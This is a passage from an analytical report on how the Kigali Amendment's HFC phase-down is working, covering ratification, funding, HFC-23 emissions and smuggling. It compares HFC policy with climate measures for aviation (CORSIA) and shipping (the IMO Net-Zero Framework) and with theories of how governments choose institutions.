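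The secretariat calculated that holding the full meeting of the parties every second year would save $1.5 to 1.7 million a year. Moving the working group online would save about $1 million. India and many other developing countries objected that online meetings would shut some of them out and that urgent decisions would pile up. In November 2026 the parties agreed only to smaller savings, such as shortening the 2027 working group meeting from five days to four.

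Political disputes from outside the treaty have also affected the compliance procedure. In November 2025 the Eastern European countries could not agree on a candidate for the Implementation Committee. Some of them were trying to remove five Central Asian states from their group. Czechia nominated itself, Russia objected, and the meeting ended with the seat empty. The parties had to call an extraordinary meeting in July 2026, where the group agreed on Azerbaijan. The dispute over the Central Asian states continued.

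HFC work may also be making it harder to finish the treaty's original task. Nitrous oxide damages the ozone layer, but the Protocol does not control it. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the panels to assess it. Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and others, replied that countries were already putting so much time and money into the Protocol and the Kigali Amendment that a new commitment could endanger both. They also objected that farming depends on nitrous oxide. Lesotho withdrew the proposal so that it could consult other African governments, and said it hoped to bring it back.

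## Results of the HFC phase-down so far

Ten years after the Kigali meeting, nearly nine in ten parties to the Montreal Protocol have joined the amendment, and governments have begun to report lower HFC production and use. Air measurements are less encouraging for HFC-23, and part of the progress on the other HFCs comes from national laws that predate the amendment.

### Which countries have joined

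By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. Many of the other 22, which allAfrica lists, are small countries such as Dominica and Timor-Leste, and several others, including Sudan, Yemen and Ukraine, have been at war. An Iranian official told the parties that American and Israeli attacks on his country's infrastructure had delayed its ratification, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38*.

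Some of the governments that bargained hardest have still not ratified the amendment. Five of the fifteen countries that won special terms at Kigali (Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan), or a third, have not done so, compared with about 9 per cent of all other parties. But India, Saudi Arabia and Russia have ratified, and India's future HFC use matters far more than that of the five. Group 2 countries lose little by waiting, because their limits start only in 2028 and the trade ban in 2033.

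### What governments report

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to UNEP's final anniversary note, published in October 2026. Part of the fall came from developed countries, most of which had to be 40 per cent below their baselines by 2024. In developing countries, production and consumption started falling in 2023, a year before any of them had a limit. UNEP called this "a significant achievement" in its July draft.

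The fall in reported HFC consumption in 2023 may partly reflect earlier stockpiling. Most developing countries had a reason to stockpile HFCs until their last baseline year, 2022. Importers that did so could sell from stock in 2023, so reported consumption would fall even if repair firms used as much as before. Chinese producers had a similar incentive, because the government later divided production quotas among them based on their output from 2020 to 2022. UNEP's totals cannot show how much of the fall came from stocks. If it was a large part, reported consumption should rise again once the stocks run out.

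Nearly all countries have met their first targets. UNEP reports that only one developed country fell short. This was probably Tajikistan, whose 2023 consumption the Ozone Secretariat lists as 457,613 tonnes of CO2e, about 8 per cent above its limit of 424,270. Almost all Group 1 developing countries kept to the 2024 freeze, though a few first had to correct their baselines.

A 40 per cent cut requires firms to buy different gases, but the freeze requires much less change from developing countries with generous baselines. Even the first cut in 2029 will put little pressure on some of them.

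### The laws that make the cuts

The amendment binds governments, which need domestic laws to control the companies that make and import HFCs. By November 2025, 162 of the 169 countries that had then ratified it reported having a licensing system for HFCs. The biggest markets have also set quotas.

The European Union began restricting HFCs before the Kigali Amendment. A 2006 directive required carmakers to stop using HFC-134a in new cars by 2017, and since 2015 the EU has given companies a shrinking quota for the HFCs they may sell. A regulation in force since March 2024 reduces the quota to zero by 2050, which is stricter than the amendment's 85 per cent cut.

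China's controls follow the amendment closely. In 2021 the government stopped companies from building new factories for the main HFCs, and since 2024 it has set national quotas of about 1.85 billion tonnes of CO2e for production and 0.9 billion for domestic use. The difference is mostly exports, so other countries' limits will affect Chinese factories as much as China's own. The environment ministry, which had no authority over HFCs when China changed its position in 2013, now allocates the quotas.

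In the United States, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 sets the cuts in total HFC production and consumption, and the EPA decides which gases manufacturers may use in new equipment. Its 2023 rule set a GWP limit of 700 for new home air conditioners from 2025, which excludes the common blend R-410A. In autumn 2025 the EPA, now under Trump, proposed to relax several of the rule's limits. The proposal would let new supermarket systems use gases with a GWP of up to 1,400 for some years, and would let installers use up old stocks of R-410A air conditioners.

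The proposal to relax the equipment rules did not alter the cuts in total HFC supply, which only Congress can change. If the EPA lets firms keep installing equipment that uses strongly warming gases while the supply shrinks, those gases will become more expensive and owners will pay more for repairs. Relaxing the rules would therefore affect the climate less than it appears to, as long as the government enforces the limit on total supply.

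The choice of treaty may also have protected HFC policy from American politics. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the UNFCCC, but six months later American delegates were in Bangkok, arguing over the budget of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund.

Some developing countries are passing laws that the amendment does not require. Nigeria plans to ban the manufacture of equipment that uses HFCs by 2030, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*.

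### National plans and a smaller fund

By October 2026, the Multilateral Fund had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries worth $174.5 million, an average of just under $2 million each. It had also spent $18.7 million helping 141 countries prepare to ratify and $21.6 million on drafting the plans, according to UNEP. Much of the money has gone to import controls, reporting systems and training, and factory conversions are only now becoming a larger part of the work.

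UNIDO, the UN agency that runs many of the projects, reports that it is helping makers of industrial refrigeration in Brazil to build ammonia systems, and that some firms have converted more product lines than the Fund is paying for. UNIDO is describing its own work, but it is a good sign that companies are spending their own money. A senior UNEP official told the parties in Kigali that the Fund's investments were helping to avoid more than 78 million tonnes of CO2e, allAfrica reports. She gave no period for the figure. The amount is about 0.1 per cent of the 80 billion tonnes that UNEP expects the amendment to prevent by 2050.

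On 7 November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is left over from earlier years. The total is 28 per cent below the record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion.

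Donors argued that the Fund already had more than it could use. The United States said in 2025 that the last replenishment was too high and that the Fund's committee would probably approve little more than half of it, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Australia made the same complaint in July 2026, and New Zealand said that overestimates caused large sums to be carried over, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The $335 million left over is more than a third of the previous replenishment, which gives their argument some support.

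China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon replied that developing countries' needs were growing and that the Fund should match TEAP's estimate. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia wanted the estimate to include more, such as the recovery and disposal of old refrigerant, which TEAP had described but not costed. The Environmental Investigation Agency recommended about $965 million more, according to KT Press. After the deal, many delegates said the sum did not reflect what countries would need over the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

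Unspent money is weak evidence that countries need less. Slow paperwork also leaves money unspent, because the Fund pays only for approved plans. The expensive years are still ahead, with Group 2's freeze, Group 1's first cut and the end of the HCFC phase-out all due by 2030. Donors have a stronger argument when they object to measuring cuts from baselines, since a country that uses less than its limit can comply with the first part of a cut without spending anything.

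The larger risk comes after 2029, because the parties can spend the leftover money only once. TEAP expects developing countries to need $1.1 to $1.3 billion from 2030 to 2032. If that is right and the Fund has used up its balance by then, donors would have to contribute at least three times as much new money as they have just agreed to. Private money will not close that gap. In September 2026, a group of climate philanthropies announced a goal of raising $100 million for HFC cuts and efficient cooling, according to KT Press's *Ten Years After Kigali Amendment, the Race to Deliver on Sustainable Cooling* (2026).

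### What the air shows about HFC-23

Scientists can check the reported HFC figures against concentrations in the air, as they did with CFC-11. In any year, emissions of a gas equal the increase in its amount in the air plus the amount that natural chemical reactions destroyed.

Emissions of HFC-23 are easy to calculate because the gas lasts about 230 years. One part per trillion of it in the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes. If the concentration is 35 parts per trillion, the air holds about 434,000 tonnes, and natural reactions destroy about 1,900 tonnes a year. If the concentration also rises by one part per trillion that year, factories must have emitted about 14,300 tonnes, of which 12,400 caused the rise and 1,900 replaced what was lost. An error of 10 per cent in the gas's lifetime would change the answer by only about 200 tonnes. HFC-134a lasts about 14 years, so reactions remove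 roughly 7 per cent of it every year, and an error in its lifetime matters much more.

The 2024 study *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* used measurements of this kind to estimate global emissions at about 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and 14,000 in 2023. Emissions fell by about a fifth after the duty to destroy HFC-23 began, but they stayed far above what governments had reported. In CO2e, the emissions from 2023 alone that the expert panels could not explain are about twice the total that UNEP says the Fund's investments are helping to avoid.

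The July draft of UNEP's anniversary note attributes only 0.03 per cent of global HFC emissions in 2020 to HFC-23 from HCFC-22 plants, a figure from the model of Purohit and colleagues. That is about 0.4 million tonnes of CO2e out of the note's total of 1.45 billion. Measured HFC-23 emissions in 2023 were about 200 million tonnes, several hundred times as much.

Nobody has fully explained the gap. Chinese rules have banned plants from venting HFC-23 since September 2021, but plants may be destroying less than they report or making unreported HCFC-22. Other chemical processes also emit HFC-23, but the 2024 study found that they probably explain only a small part of the gap, and that this estimate is very uncertain. On present evidence, China cannot account for the whole gap, because the science panel's estimate for eastern China covers at most half of it.

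HCFC-22 plants will go on producing HFC-23 after 2030, even once HCFC-22 is no longer used as a refrigerant, because chemical companies also use HCFC-22 as a raw material, mainly for fluorinated plastics. The Protocol does not limit that use, which is growing. At those plants, the duty to destroy HFC-23 will matter more than the caps on refrigerants.

### Illegal trade

Quotas make HFCs scarce and expensive in one country while they stay cheap in the next, which encourages smuggling. Even a small cylinder holding 10 kilograms of the usual supermarket blend, which has a GWP of about 3,900, counts as 39 tonnes of CO2e. In 2021 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that illegal HFC imports into the European Union equalled 20 to 30 per cent of the legal trade. The figure is better read as evidence of a serious problem than as a precise share, because nobody can measure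 smuggling directly and the group has an interest in showing that it is large.

In Africa, illegally traded refrigerant is often also mislabelled. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports a joint statement by civil society groups warning that this puts technicians at risk. A cylinder marked as HFC-134a may, for example, contain something flammable. The groups also complained about inefficient second-hand equipment, which can bring old refrigerants into a country without counting toward its limit.

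Smuggling distorts the figures of individual countries more than the world total. If a smuggler takes some of a factory's reported output into another country, that country's consumption looks lower than it is, but the gas is still counted in world production. World production fell in 2024 along with consumption, so smuggling cannot explain the decline unless some factories are also hiding what they make, as happened with CFC-11.

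Cameroon, speaking for the African countries, asked the parties in November 2026 to agree on better licensing systems, customs training and tools against illegal trade. The parties did not reach a decision and will return to the proposal in 2027. One point of disagreement, according to EcoPortal, was whether the secretariat's reports should cover online marketplaces.

### How much of this the amendment caused

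HFC emissions were growing more slowly than expected even before the amendment's first limits began in 2019. Velders and colleagues found that emissions in 2017 to 2019 were about 20 per cent below earlier projections, mainly because supermarkets and factories used less HFC-143a, a strong greenhouse gas in refrigeration blends. Companies may have changed gases because they expected limits, in which case the negotiations deserve some credit, but nobody has shown how much.

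The same study separates the effect of existing laws from that of the amendment, leaving out HFC-23.

| Projection by Velders and colleagues | Emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes CO2e) | Warming from HFCs by 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4.0–5.3 | 0.28–0.44 |
| Current trends and existing national laws | 1.9–3.6 | 0.14–0.31 |
| Kigali Amendment as well | 0.9–1.0 | About 0.04 |

UNEP credits the amendment with avoiding up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and IISD quotes a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Velders and colleagues estimate that the amendment avoids 0.10 to 0.27°C beyond the 0.13 or 0.14°C avoided by current trends and existing laws. The 0.5°C figure is based on an older projection that assumed no controls on HFCs, so it includes the effect of European rules that were already in force when the parties met in Kigali.

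But this way of dividing the credit probably understates the amendment's effect. The American law, which the study treats as existing, dates from 2020 and has the same final cut as the amendment. Congress might have passed some limit anyway, since American firms wanted to sell the substitutes, but it is very unlikely to have picked the same schedule by chance.

China is the clearest case of the amendment's effect. It had no cap on HFC production in 2016, and now has one that starts in the year the amendment requires and is set by the amendment's formula. Limits in export markets would not have made the government cap domestic sales, though they might have pushed Chinese firms towards other gases. India's HFC use can still grow until 2028, so most of the projected benefit from India depends on decisions its government has yet to make.

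All these estimates of avoided warming are differences between model runs, and the projections assume that countries comply. Temperature records cannot confirm them yet, because the cuts so far are tiny compared with the roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide the world emits every year, and any effect on temperature is far smaller than natural year-to-year variation. Concentrations of HFCs in the air are a better check, but they will lag behind consumption because of the gas already in machines.

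Equipment in Vietnam still held about 49,000 tonnes of HCFCs and HFCs in 2024, equivalent to 85 million tonnes of CO2 if it all escaped, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The amendment does not require anyone to recover these gases. In November 2026 Vietnam's legislature passed a law to promote their collection and recycling, and the Multilateral Fund is paying 127 countries to work out how much they have and how to collect it.

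## Aviation and shipping emissions under ICAO and the IMO

Emissions from international flights and voyages are the main comparison with HFCs, because governments gave these emissions to other bodies instead of adding them to a treaty's own controls. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol left them out of national targets. Its Article 2.2 told industrialised countries to limit or reduce them by "working through" two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). ICAO adopted an offsetting scheme in 2016, but no airline has yet had to hand in a credit under it. The IMO has regulated the design of new ships since 2013, but in December 2026 its members postponed a price on ships' emissions for the second time.

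### Whose emissions these are

HFCs leave a factory or cross a border in bulk, so one government can be held responsible for each tonne. A container ship may fly the Liberian flag, belong to a Greek company and carry Chinese goods to Brazil on fuel from Singapore, and each of those countries could argue that another is responsible for the emissions. In 1996 the climate treaty's technical advisers considered eight ways of dividing them up, but governments never agreed on one. Assigning emissions to the country where a ship buys its fuel would have given Singapore, the largest refuelling port, a very large total, and ships could have refuelled elsewhere. If emissions were assigned by flag, much of the total would have gone to Panama and Liberia, which register ships for foreign owners.

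Countries still report this fuel to the UNFCCC separately from their national totals. Pledges under the Paris Agreement do not cover international shipping either (Gabbatiss, 2025, *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*).

Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol is an example of delegation, in which the members of one treaty pass a problem to another body. It did much less than an amendment would have. At Kigali, the governments that would have to cut HFCs wrote the dates into the treaty themselves and tied them to its fund and compliance procedure. Article 2.2 set no target or deadline and had no fallback in case the agencies failed to act. Kyoto's members had no authority over ICAO or the IMO, and the United States, which never ratified Kyoto, has a vote in both. Aviation authorities and transport ministries usually lead delegations at the two agencies, whereas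 environment ministries led many of those at the ozone talks.

Questions of legal authority held up the HFC talks for six years, but they were a smaller problem for aviation and shipping. The IMO's main pollution treaty, MARPOL, had gained an annex on air pollution in 1997, which its members could amend. ICAO already set noise and exhaust standards for aircraft.

### Equal treatment and differentiated responsibilities

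Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol applied only to industrialised countries, in keeping with the principle of differentiated responsibilities. ICAO and the IMO, by contrast, start from equal treatment. The Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty, requires each country to apply its air regulations to all aircraft, whatever their nationality. Under MARPOL, the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, port inspectors may not treat ships from countries outside the treaty more favourably than other ships.

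The agencies need a rule that applies regardless of nationality because ships and aircraft move between countries. An owner can quickly re-register a ship under another flag, and developing countries register most of the world's tonnage. A limit only on ships from rich countries would therefore have missed most of the fleet and led some owners of the remaining ships to re-register them elsewhere.

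China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia objected that a uniform rule would impose on them, through a transport agency, a burden that the climate treaties had spared them. Developing countries made a similar complaint about HFCs, and the ozone treaty could meet it by giving them later dates. That is harder in shipping because a fuel standard applies to individual ships rather than countries, and with different dates, two ships loading at the same dock for the same voyage would face different costs. ICAO dealt with this problem by exempting whole routes, while bargaining at the IMO has mostly been about money.

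### How an airline's obligation is worked out

The European Union put pressure on ICAO to act in 2012 by requiring airlines to hand in emission allowances for all flights to and from its airports. The United States, China and India objected, and the EU suspended the rule for flights beyond Europe to give ICAO time. ICAO's assembly adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) in October 2016, just over a week before the Kigali Amendment was adopted.

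CORSIA requires airlines to buy carbon credits to cover the industry's growth in emissions above a baseline, but it does not cap what they emit. Each credit represents a tonne of CO2 that a project elsewhere has avoided or removed. The scheme covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part, and all airlines flying that route have the same duties, except very small operators. Joining was voluntary for the pilot phase (2021 to 2023) and the first phase (2024 to 2026). About 130 countries are in the first phase, but China, India, Brazil and Russia stayed out. From 2027 to 2035, all countries with a sizeable share of world air traffic should take part, except the least developed, small island and landlocked developing countries, which may volunteer.

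ICAO adds up each year's emissions on the covered routes, subtracts the baseline, and divides the excess by the total. The result is the sector's growth factor. Each airline multiplies its own emissions on those routes by this factor to find how many credits it owes.

Suppose the covered routes produced 400 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 in 2019 and produce 425 Mt this year. The baseline is now 85 per cent of the 2019 figure, or 340 Mt. This year's emissions exceed it by 85 Mt, so the growth factor is 85/425, or 20 per cent. An airline that emitted 5 Mt owes 1 million credits, even if its own emissions have fallen. Until 2033, each tonne an airline cuts reduces its obligation by only about a fifth of a credit. From 2033, 15 per cent of the obligation will depend on the airline's own growth.

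ICAO has changed the baseline twice. The 2016 plan was to use the average of 2019 and 2020. The pandemic grounded most flights in 2020, which would have made that average very low, so ICAO's council switched to 2019 alone for the pilot phase. The assembly set the 85 per cent figure in 2022. The table applies all three rules to the same example, assuming that emissions in 2020 were half those of 2019.

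| Baseline rule | Baseline (Mt) | Growth factor | Credits the airline owes (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020 (the 2016 plan) | 300 | 29% | 1.47 |
| 2019 only (pilot phase) | 400 | 6% | 0.29 |
| 85% of 2019 (since 2024) | 340 | 20% | 1.00 |

Airlines had a good case for relief in 2020, since nobody had meant to penalise them for a pandemic. But emissions then stayed below the 2019 level throughout the three-year pilot phase, so airlines owed nothing for that period.

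The baseline also rises when countries join, because it then includes more routes. IATA, the airlines' trade association, expects airlines to owe somewhat less for 2026 than for 2025, partly because Dominica and Viet Nam joined in 2026, according to text that Thome reproduces in *CORSIA* (2026).

### A shortage of credits

IATA expects airlines to need between 169.5 and 214.8 million credits for the first phase, which they must hand in by the end of January 2028. ICAO decides which crediting programmes qualify, on the advice of a technical body. The project's host government must also authorise the credits for use abroad and agree not to count the same emission cuts towards its own climate pledge. By August 2026 host governments had authorised about 72 million credits, according to CAPA's *CORSIA EEU supply growing but falling 'well short' of units needed* (2026).

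Reuters was gloomier in *First global airline emissions scheme faces 'a litmus test'* (November 2026). It estimated that the available credits would meet at most a quarter of demand and that only 11 countries could supply any. Some governments were holding back credits they might need for their own targets, and Brazil had not begun to authorise projects. A trading house told Reuters that only about 5 per cent of older credits qualify for such compulsory schemes. The strict rules partly explain the shortage, but they are an improvement on the Clean Development Mechanism, which issued suspect HFC-23 credits.

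Credits cost about $12 to $13 each. In the example above, where an airline owes one credit for every five tonnes it emits, that is about $2.50 per tonne of CO2, or $8 per tonne of jet fuel. Prices may rise as the deadline approaches. Roland Berger, a consultancy, told Reuters that at $20 to $50 a credit, the first phase could cost airlines $3.6 to $9 billion, or 5 to 12 per cent of their projected profits for 2026. National governments enforce the scheme. Britain has proposed a penalty of £100 for each missing credit, and several other countries have not yet settled theirs.

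Even if airlines find all the credits, these will cover only about a tenth of what international flights emit in the three years. The flights will go on emitting as before, because cleaner fuels still make no significant difference. Emissions from international aviation more than doubled between 1990 and 2019. In 2022 ICAO's members also adopted a goal of net-zero CO2 by 2050, but they did not divide it among countries or airlines.

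### Efficiency rules and emission targets at the IMO

In July 2011 the IMO agreed a limit on the CO2 that new ships are designed to emit per tonne of cargo per mile. The limit took effect in 2013 and has tightened in stages, to 30 per cent below the average of ships built around the turn of the century. The IMO normally works by consensus, but the dispute over equal treatment went to a vote. Forty-nine countries voted in favour, and five, including China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, voted against. As a concession, the rules let governments waive the limit for ships under their flag for up to four years, and they include a promise of technical help for developing countries.

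The IMO later brought the last stage forward by three years for container ships and several other types, which suggests that the early limits had been easy to meet. Design limits also take effect slowly, because large ships last about 25 years, and such limits do not restrain the growth of trade. The IMO estimates that shipping emitted about 1.08 billion tonnes of CO2e in 2018, almost 10 per cent more than in 2012.

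In 2018 the IMO's members set a goal of at least halving emissions from their 2008 level by 2050. In 2023 they replaced it with a goal of net zero "by or around" 2050, with cuts of at least 20 per cent by 2030 and 70 per cent by 2040. Neither strategy is legally binding. Rules from 2021 added a yearly efficiency rating for existing ships, but a ship with poor ratings only has to file a plan to improve. The 2023 strategy also aimed for cleaner fuels to supply at least 5 per cent of shipping's energy by 2030, but in late 2026 they supplied less than 1 per cent, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026).

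### The Net-Zero Framework's fuel standard and price

The Net-Zero Framework, which the IMO's environment committee approved in April 2025, would amend MARPOL to make shipowners pay for part of their ships' emissions. It would apply to ocean-going ships of any flag over 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce more than 85 per cent of the sector's emissions.

The framework sets a standard for the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, counted from the oil well to the ship's engine. It has two targets, both measured against ordinary fuel. The easier target is a cut of 4 per cent in 2028, rising to 30 per cent in 2035, and the harder one rises from 17 to 43 per cent over the same period. Owners pay $100 a tonne for emissions between the two targets. For emissions above the easier target, they pay $380 a tonne or buy surplus units from a cleaner ship.

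A ship that emits 10,000 tonnes of CO2e in 2028 on ordinary fuel would pay $380 per tonne on 400 tonnes and $100 per tonne on another 1,300, a total of $282,000. The average over all its emissions would be $28 per tonne, about eleven times the cost per tonne in the CORSIA example. If the prices stayed the same, the average would rise to $127 by 2035.

But $28 a tonne adds only about $2.60 to the cost of a gigajoule of fuel oil. In October 2026, fuel oil in Singapore cost $22.78 per gigajoule and sustainable methanol $48.47, according to Cyprus Mail. Most owners would therefore find it cheaper to pay than to switch. A few might gain by switching early, if they could sell their surplus units for close to $380 and collect the framework's rewards for near-zero fuels. Researchers at University College London (UCL), whom Gabbatiss cites, expected the framework to bring emissions only 10 per cent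 below the 2008 level by 2030, half the cut the IMO's strategy calls for.

The money would go into an IMO fund to reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries. UCL expected the fund to collect $11 to $12 billion a year at first, so one year's income would be more than eleven times the Montreal Protocol's record three-year replenishment.

Pacific island states had wanted a charge of at least $150 on every tonne of shipping emissions. Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia and others replied that this would raise the cost of developing countries' exports. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, found that a charge of $150 to $300 alongside a separate fuel standard would reduce world output the least if the revenue went to the poorest countries and island states. Brazil called the results "nonsensical". The governments of the poorest countries and island states could not be sure that they would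 receive the revenue.

### The votes of 2025

Saudi Arabia demanded a vote on the framework in April 2025 and lost it by 63 to 16. China, India, Brazil and the EU countries voted in favour. Twenty-five countries abstained, including the Pacific islands, which thought the framework was too weak. The United States had walked out of the talks that week and warned of "reciprocal measures".

The approved text still had to be adopted at a special session in October. On 12 August, four members of the US cabinet issued a joint statement against the framework. On 10 October, four days before the session, the administration said that countries supporting the framework could face port fees or bans, visa restrictions and sanctions. *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, quotes the administration's description of the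 plan as a "European-led neocolonial export of global climate regulations".

Adopting the framework needed two-thirds of the votes cast by parties to MARPOL's air-pollution annex. On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year, which needed only a simple majority. The motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus, both big shipowning countries, abstained while most of the EU voted to continue, according to Riviera Maritime Media's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Some governments that had backed the framework in April voted for the delay, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

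The threats probably changed some votes, but nobody can say how many, because a government could also have wanted a delay to avoid an open split. Supporters had little to gain by forcing a vote on adoption, since 25 votes against would have been enough to defeat 49 in favour.

Opponents also disputed tacit acceptance, the procedure that normally makes the IMO quick. Under this procedure, a change to MARPOL takes effect 16 months after members adopt it and binds all parties except those that formally object. It fails only if, within ten months, a third of the parties object, or parties that register half of the world's tonnage do. In October 2025 some governments wanted to require explicit acceptance instead. According to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, this issue brought the division into the open.

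### The second postponement

At its meeting in April and May 2026, the committee set up a working group and allowed members to propose changes to the approved text. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the September talks left the framework largely intact, although the United States and several oil producers pressed to weaken it. Further talks from 23 to 27 November did not settle the differences. The committee met again on 30 November and dropped its plan to reopen the special session that Friday.

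The shipping talks finished on 4 December with a three-page outline for further negotiation. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two later, but does not set the date of the split or the size of the cuts. It also lets owners who miss their target invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Since these investments could earn a return, an owner might profit from missing the target.

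The April 2025 text is formally still under consideration. Talks resume in April and October 2027, and MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the earliest start is 2029 and that ships would first have to comply in 2030. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, called the result "tangible progress". Tonga's delegation expected the main disputes to return at the next session, which looks more realistic because the numbers are open to negotiation again.

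### How far the agencies are to blame

Defenders of the agencies can point to the IMO's reach. Parties to MARPOL's air-pollution annex register more than 97 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, and port inspectors can check foreign ships, so registering a ship outside the treaty gives its owner little protection. The IMO's specialists know how ships work and already collect fuel data from the larger ones. Tacit acceptance is faster than the ratification that the Kigali Amendment needed, and a minority cannot block an amendment by refusing to discuss it, as opponents of HFC controls did in Bali. The IMO has also shown that it can impose a costly rule. Since 2020 it has required ships to cut the sulphur in their fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent or clean their exhaust.

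Critics reply that the agencies serve the industries they regulate. IMO members pay dues mainly according to the size of their fleets, so Panama and Liberia are among the largest contributors, and private companies run some of the ship registers. InfluenceMap, a group that studies corporate lobbying, found in 2017 that almost a third of the countries at an IMO environment meeting had business representatives in their delegations. Tacit acceptance gives Panama and Liberia more weight. They register about a third of world tonnage, so they need allies with only another sixth of it to stop a rule after its adoption. Both opposed the framework in December 2026, according to an observer quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026).

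Industry influence may well explain the lenient design limits of 2011 and the relief for airlines in 2020, but it explains the recent failures at the IMO less well. Before the April 2025 vote, the International Chamber of Shipping, whose members represent more than 80 per cent of commercial ships, supported a charge on emissions, though of only $20 a tonne. Before the December 2026 meeting, 107 shipping organisations asked for a workable global rule (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*). The strongest opposition came from the United States and oil exporters, which could have resisted a carbon price in any forum. It is also hard to argue that the UNFCCC would have done better, because its summit in Turkey had ended without an agreement only weeks before the December meeting.

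Shipping is also a much harder problem than refrigerants. At October's prices, replacing fuel oil with sustainable methanol costs roughly $275 to $350 per tonne of CO2e avoided. TEAP expected three of the four HFC proposals to cost the Multilateral Fund between 5 and 16 cents a tonne. The Fund did not pay every cost of the phase-down, but the difference in cost is so large that choosing a better treaty for shipping could not have closed it.

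Delegation is partly to blame for the early delay. Governments took 14 years after Kyoto to agree the first limit on ship design and 19 to agree CORSIA, and Article 2.2 set no deadline. Pressure came from outside when the EU began to charge airlines for their emissions. The EU now also charges ships and has proposed to widen its aviation scheme from 2029. ICAO warns that this could make airlines pay twice and undermine CORSIA. But airlines and shipowners prefer one global rule to several regional ones, so the EU's plans put some of the same pressure on them that national HFC limits put on Chinese exporters in 2013.

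## How to judge whether an existing treaty can take on a new problem

Governments agreed on binding cuts in HFCs through the ozone treaty, but at ICAO and the IMO they have so far agreed on an offsetting scheme for airlines and efficiency limits for ships. Several political science theories about when governments turn to an existing institution explain part of the difference. The cases of plastic waste and nitrous oxide help show what else an existing treaty needs to take on a new problem.

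### What the theories predict for HFCs

*Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, by Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, describes four options that governments consider in order: use the institution that normally handles such problems, select another existing one, change an institution's basic rules, or create a new institution. Governments move to the next option only when the earlier ones clearly fail, and they stop at the first that is good enough. Adjusting minor rules counts as use, while revising a major treaty counts as change. The book's theory chapter, *International institutional choice* (2013), adds that the better existing institutions suit the problem, the more likely governments are to work within them.

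For HFCs, this means governments should have tried the climate treaties first and considered a new treaty last, which is roughly what they did. Kyoto covered HFCs from 1997 without limiting them, the first proposal to use the ozone treaty came in 2009, and all four proposals in 2016 were to amend it. Jupille and his co-authors also expect a search that goes this far down the list to be slow and difficult, and this one was. But they assume that governments want to cooperate and only have to choose where. Some governments that defended the climate treaties as the right place for HFCs probably liked that those treaties set no limit on HFCs.

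Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, argue that governments merge two regimes when cooperation on one problem makes the other worse, but not when it helps. The usual view is that both kinds of effect, known as spillovers, lead to mergers. If ozone policy happens to help the climate, governments get that benefit anyway and have no reason to change an arrangement that works. But if it harms the climate, they need a say over ozone policy to limit the damage.

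The ozone treaty has had both effects. Phasing out CFCs helped the climate a lot, and governments kept the two regimes apart. Phasing out HCFCs then pushed users towards HFCs, and governments eventually brought HFCs under the ozone treaty. The theory therefore fits the direction of these decisions but does not explain their timing, since the parties were already asking their experts about the warming effect of substitutes in 1994. Governments also stopped far short of merging the two regimes. They added one group of gases to the ozone treaty and left emissions reporting with the climate treaties.

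Oberthür and Gehring's *Institutional Interaction* studies how one institution affects another, and Gehring and Oberthür (2009) distinguish four routes. One institution can pass on knowledge, make commitments that affect what members do elsewhere, change the behaviour of firms and people, or affect something in nature that the other institution is trying to protect. HFCs became a problem mainly through changes in behaviour, because firms switched to them to comply with the ozone treaty. This suggests that when firms cause a new problem by complying with a treaty, that treaty is a good candidate to take the problem on because it already reaches those firms, though it does not mean that the ozone treaty had to take on HFCs.

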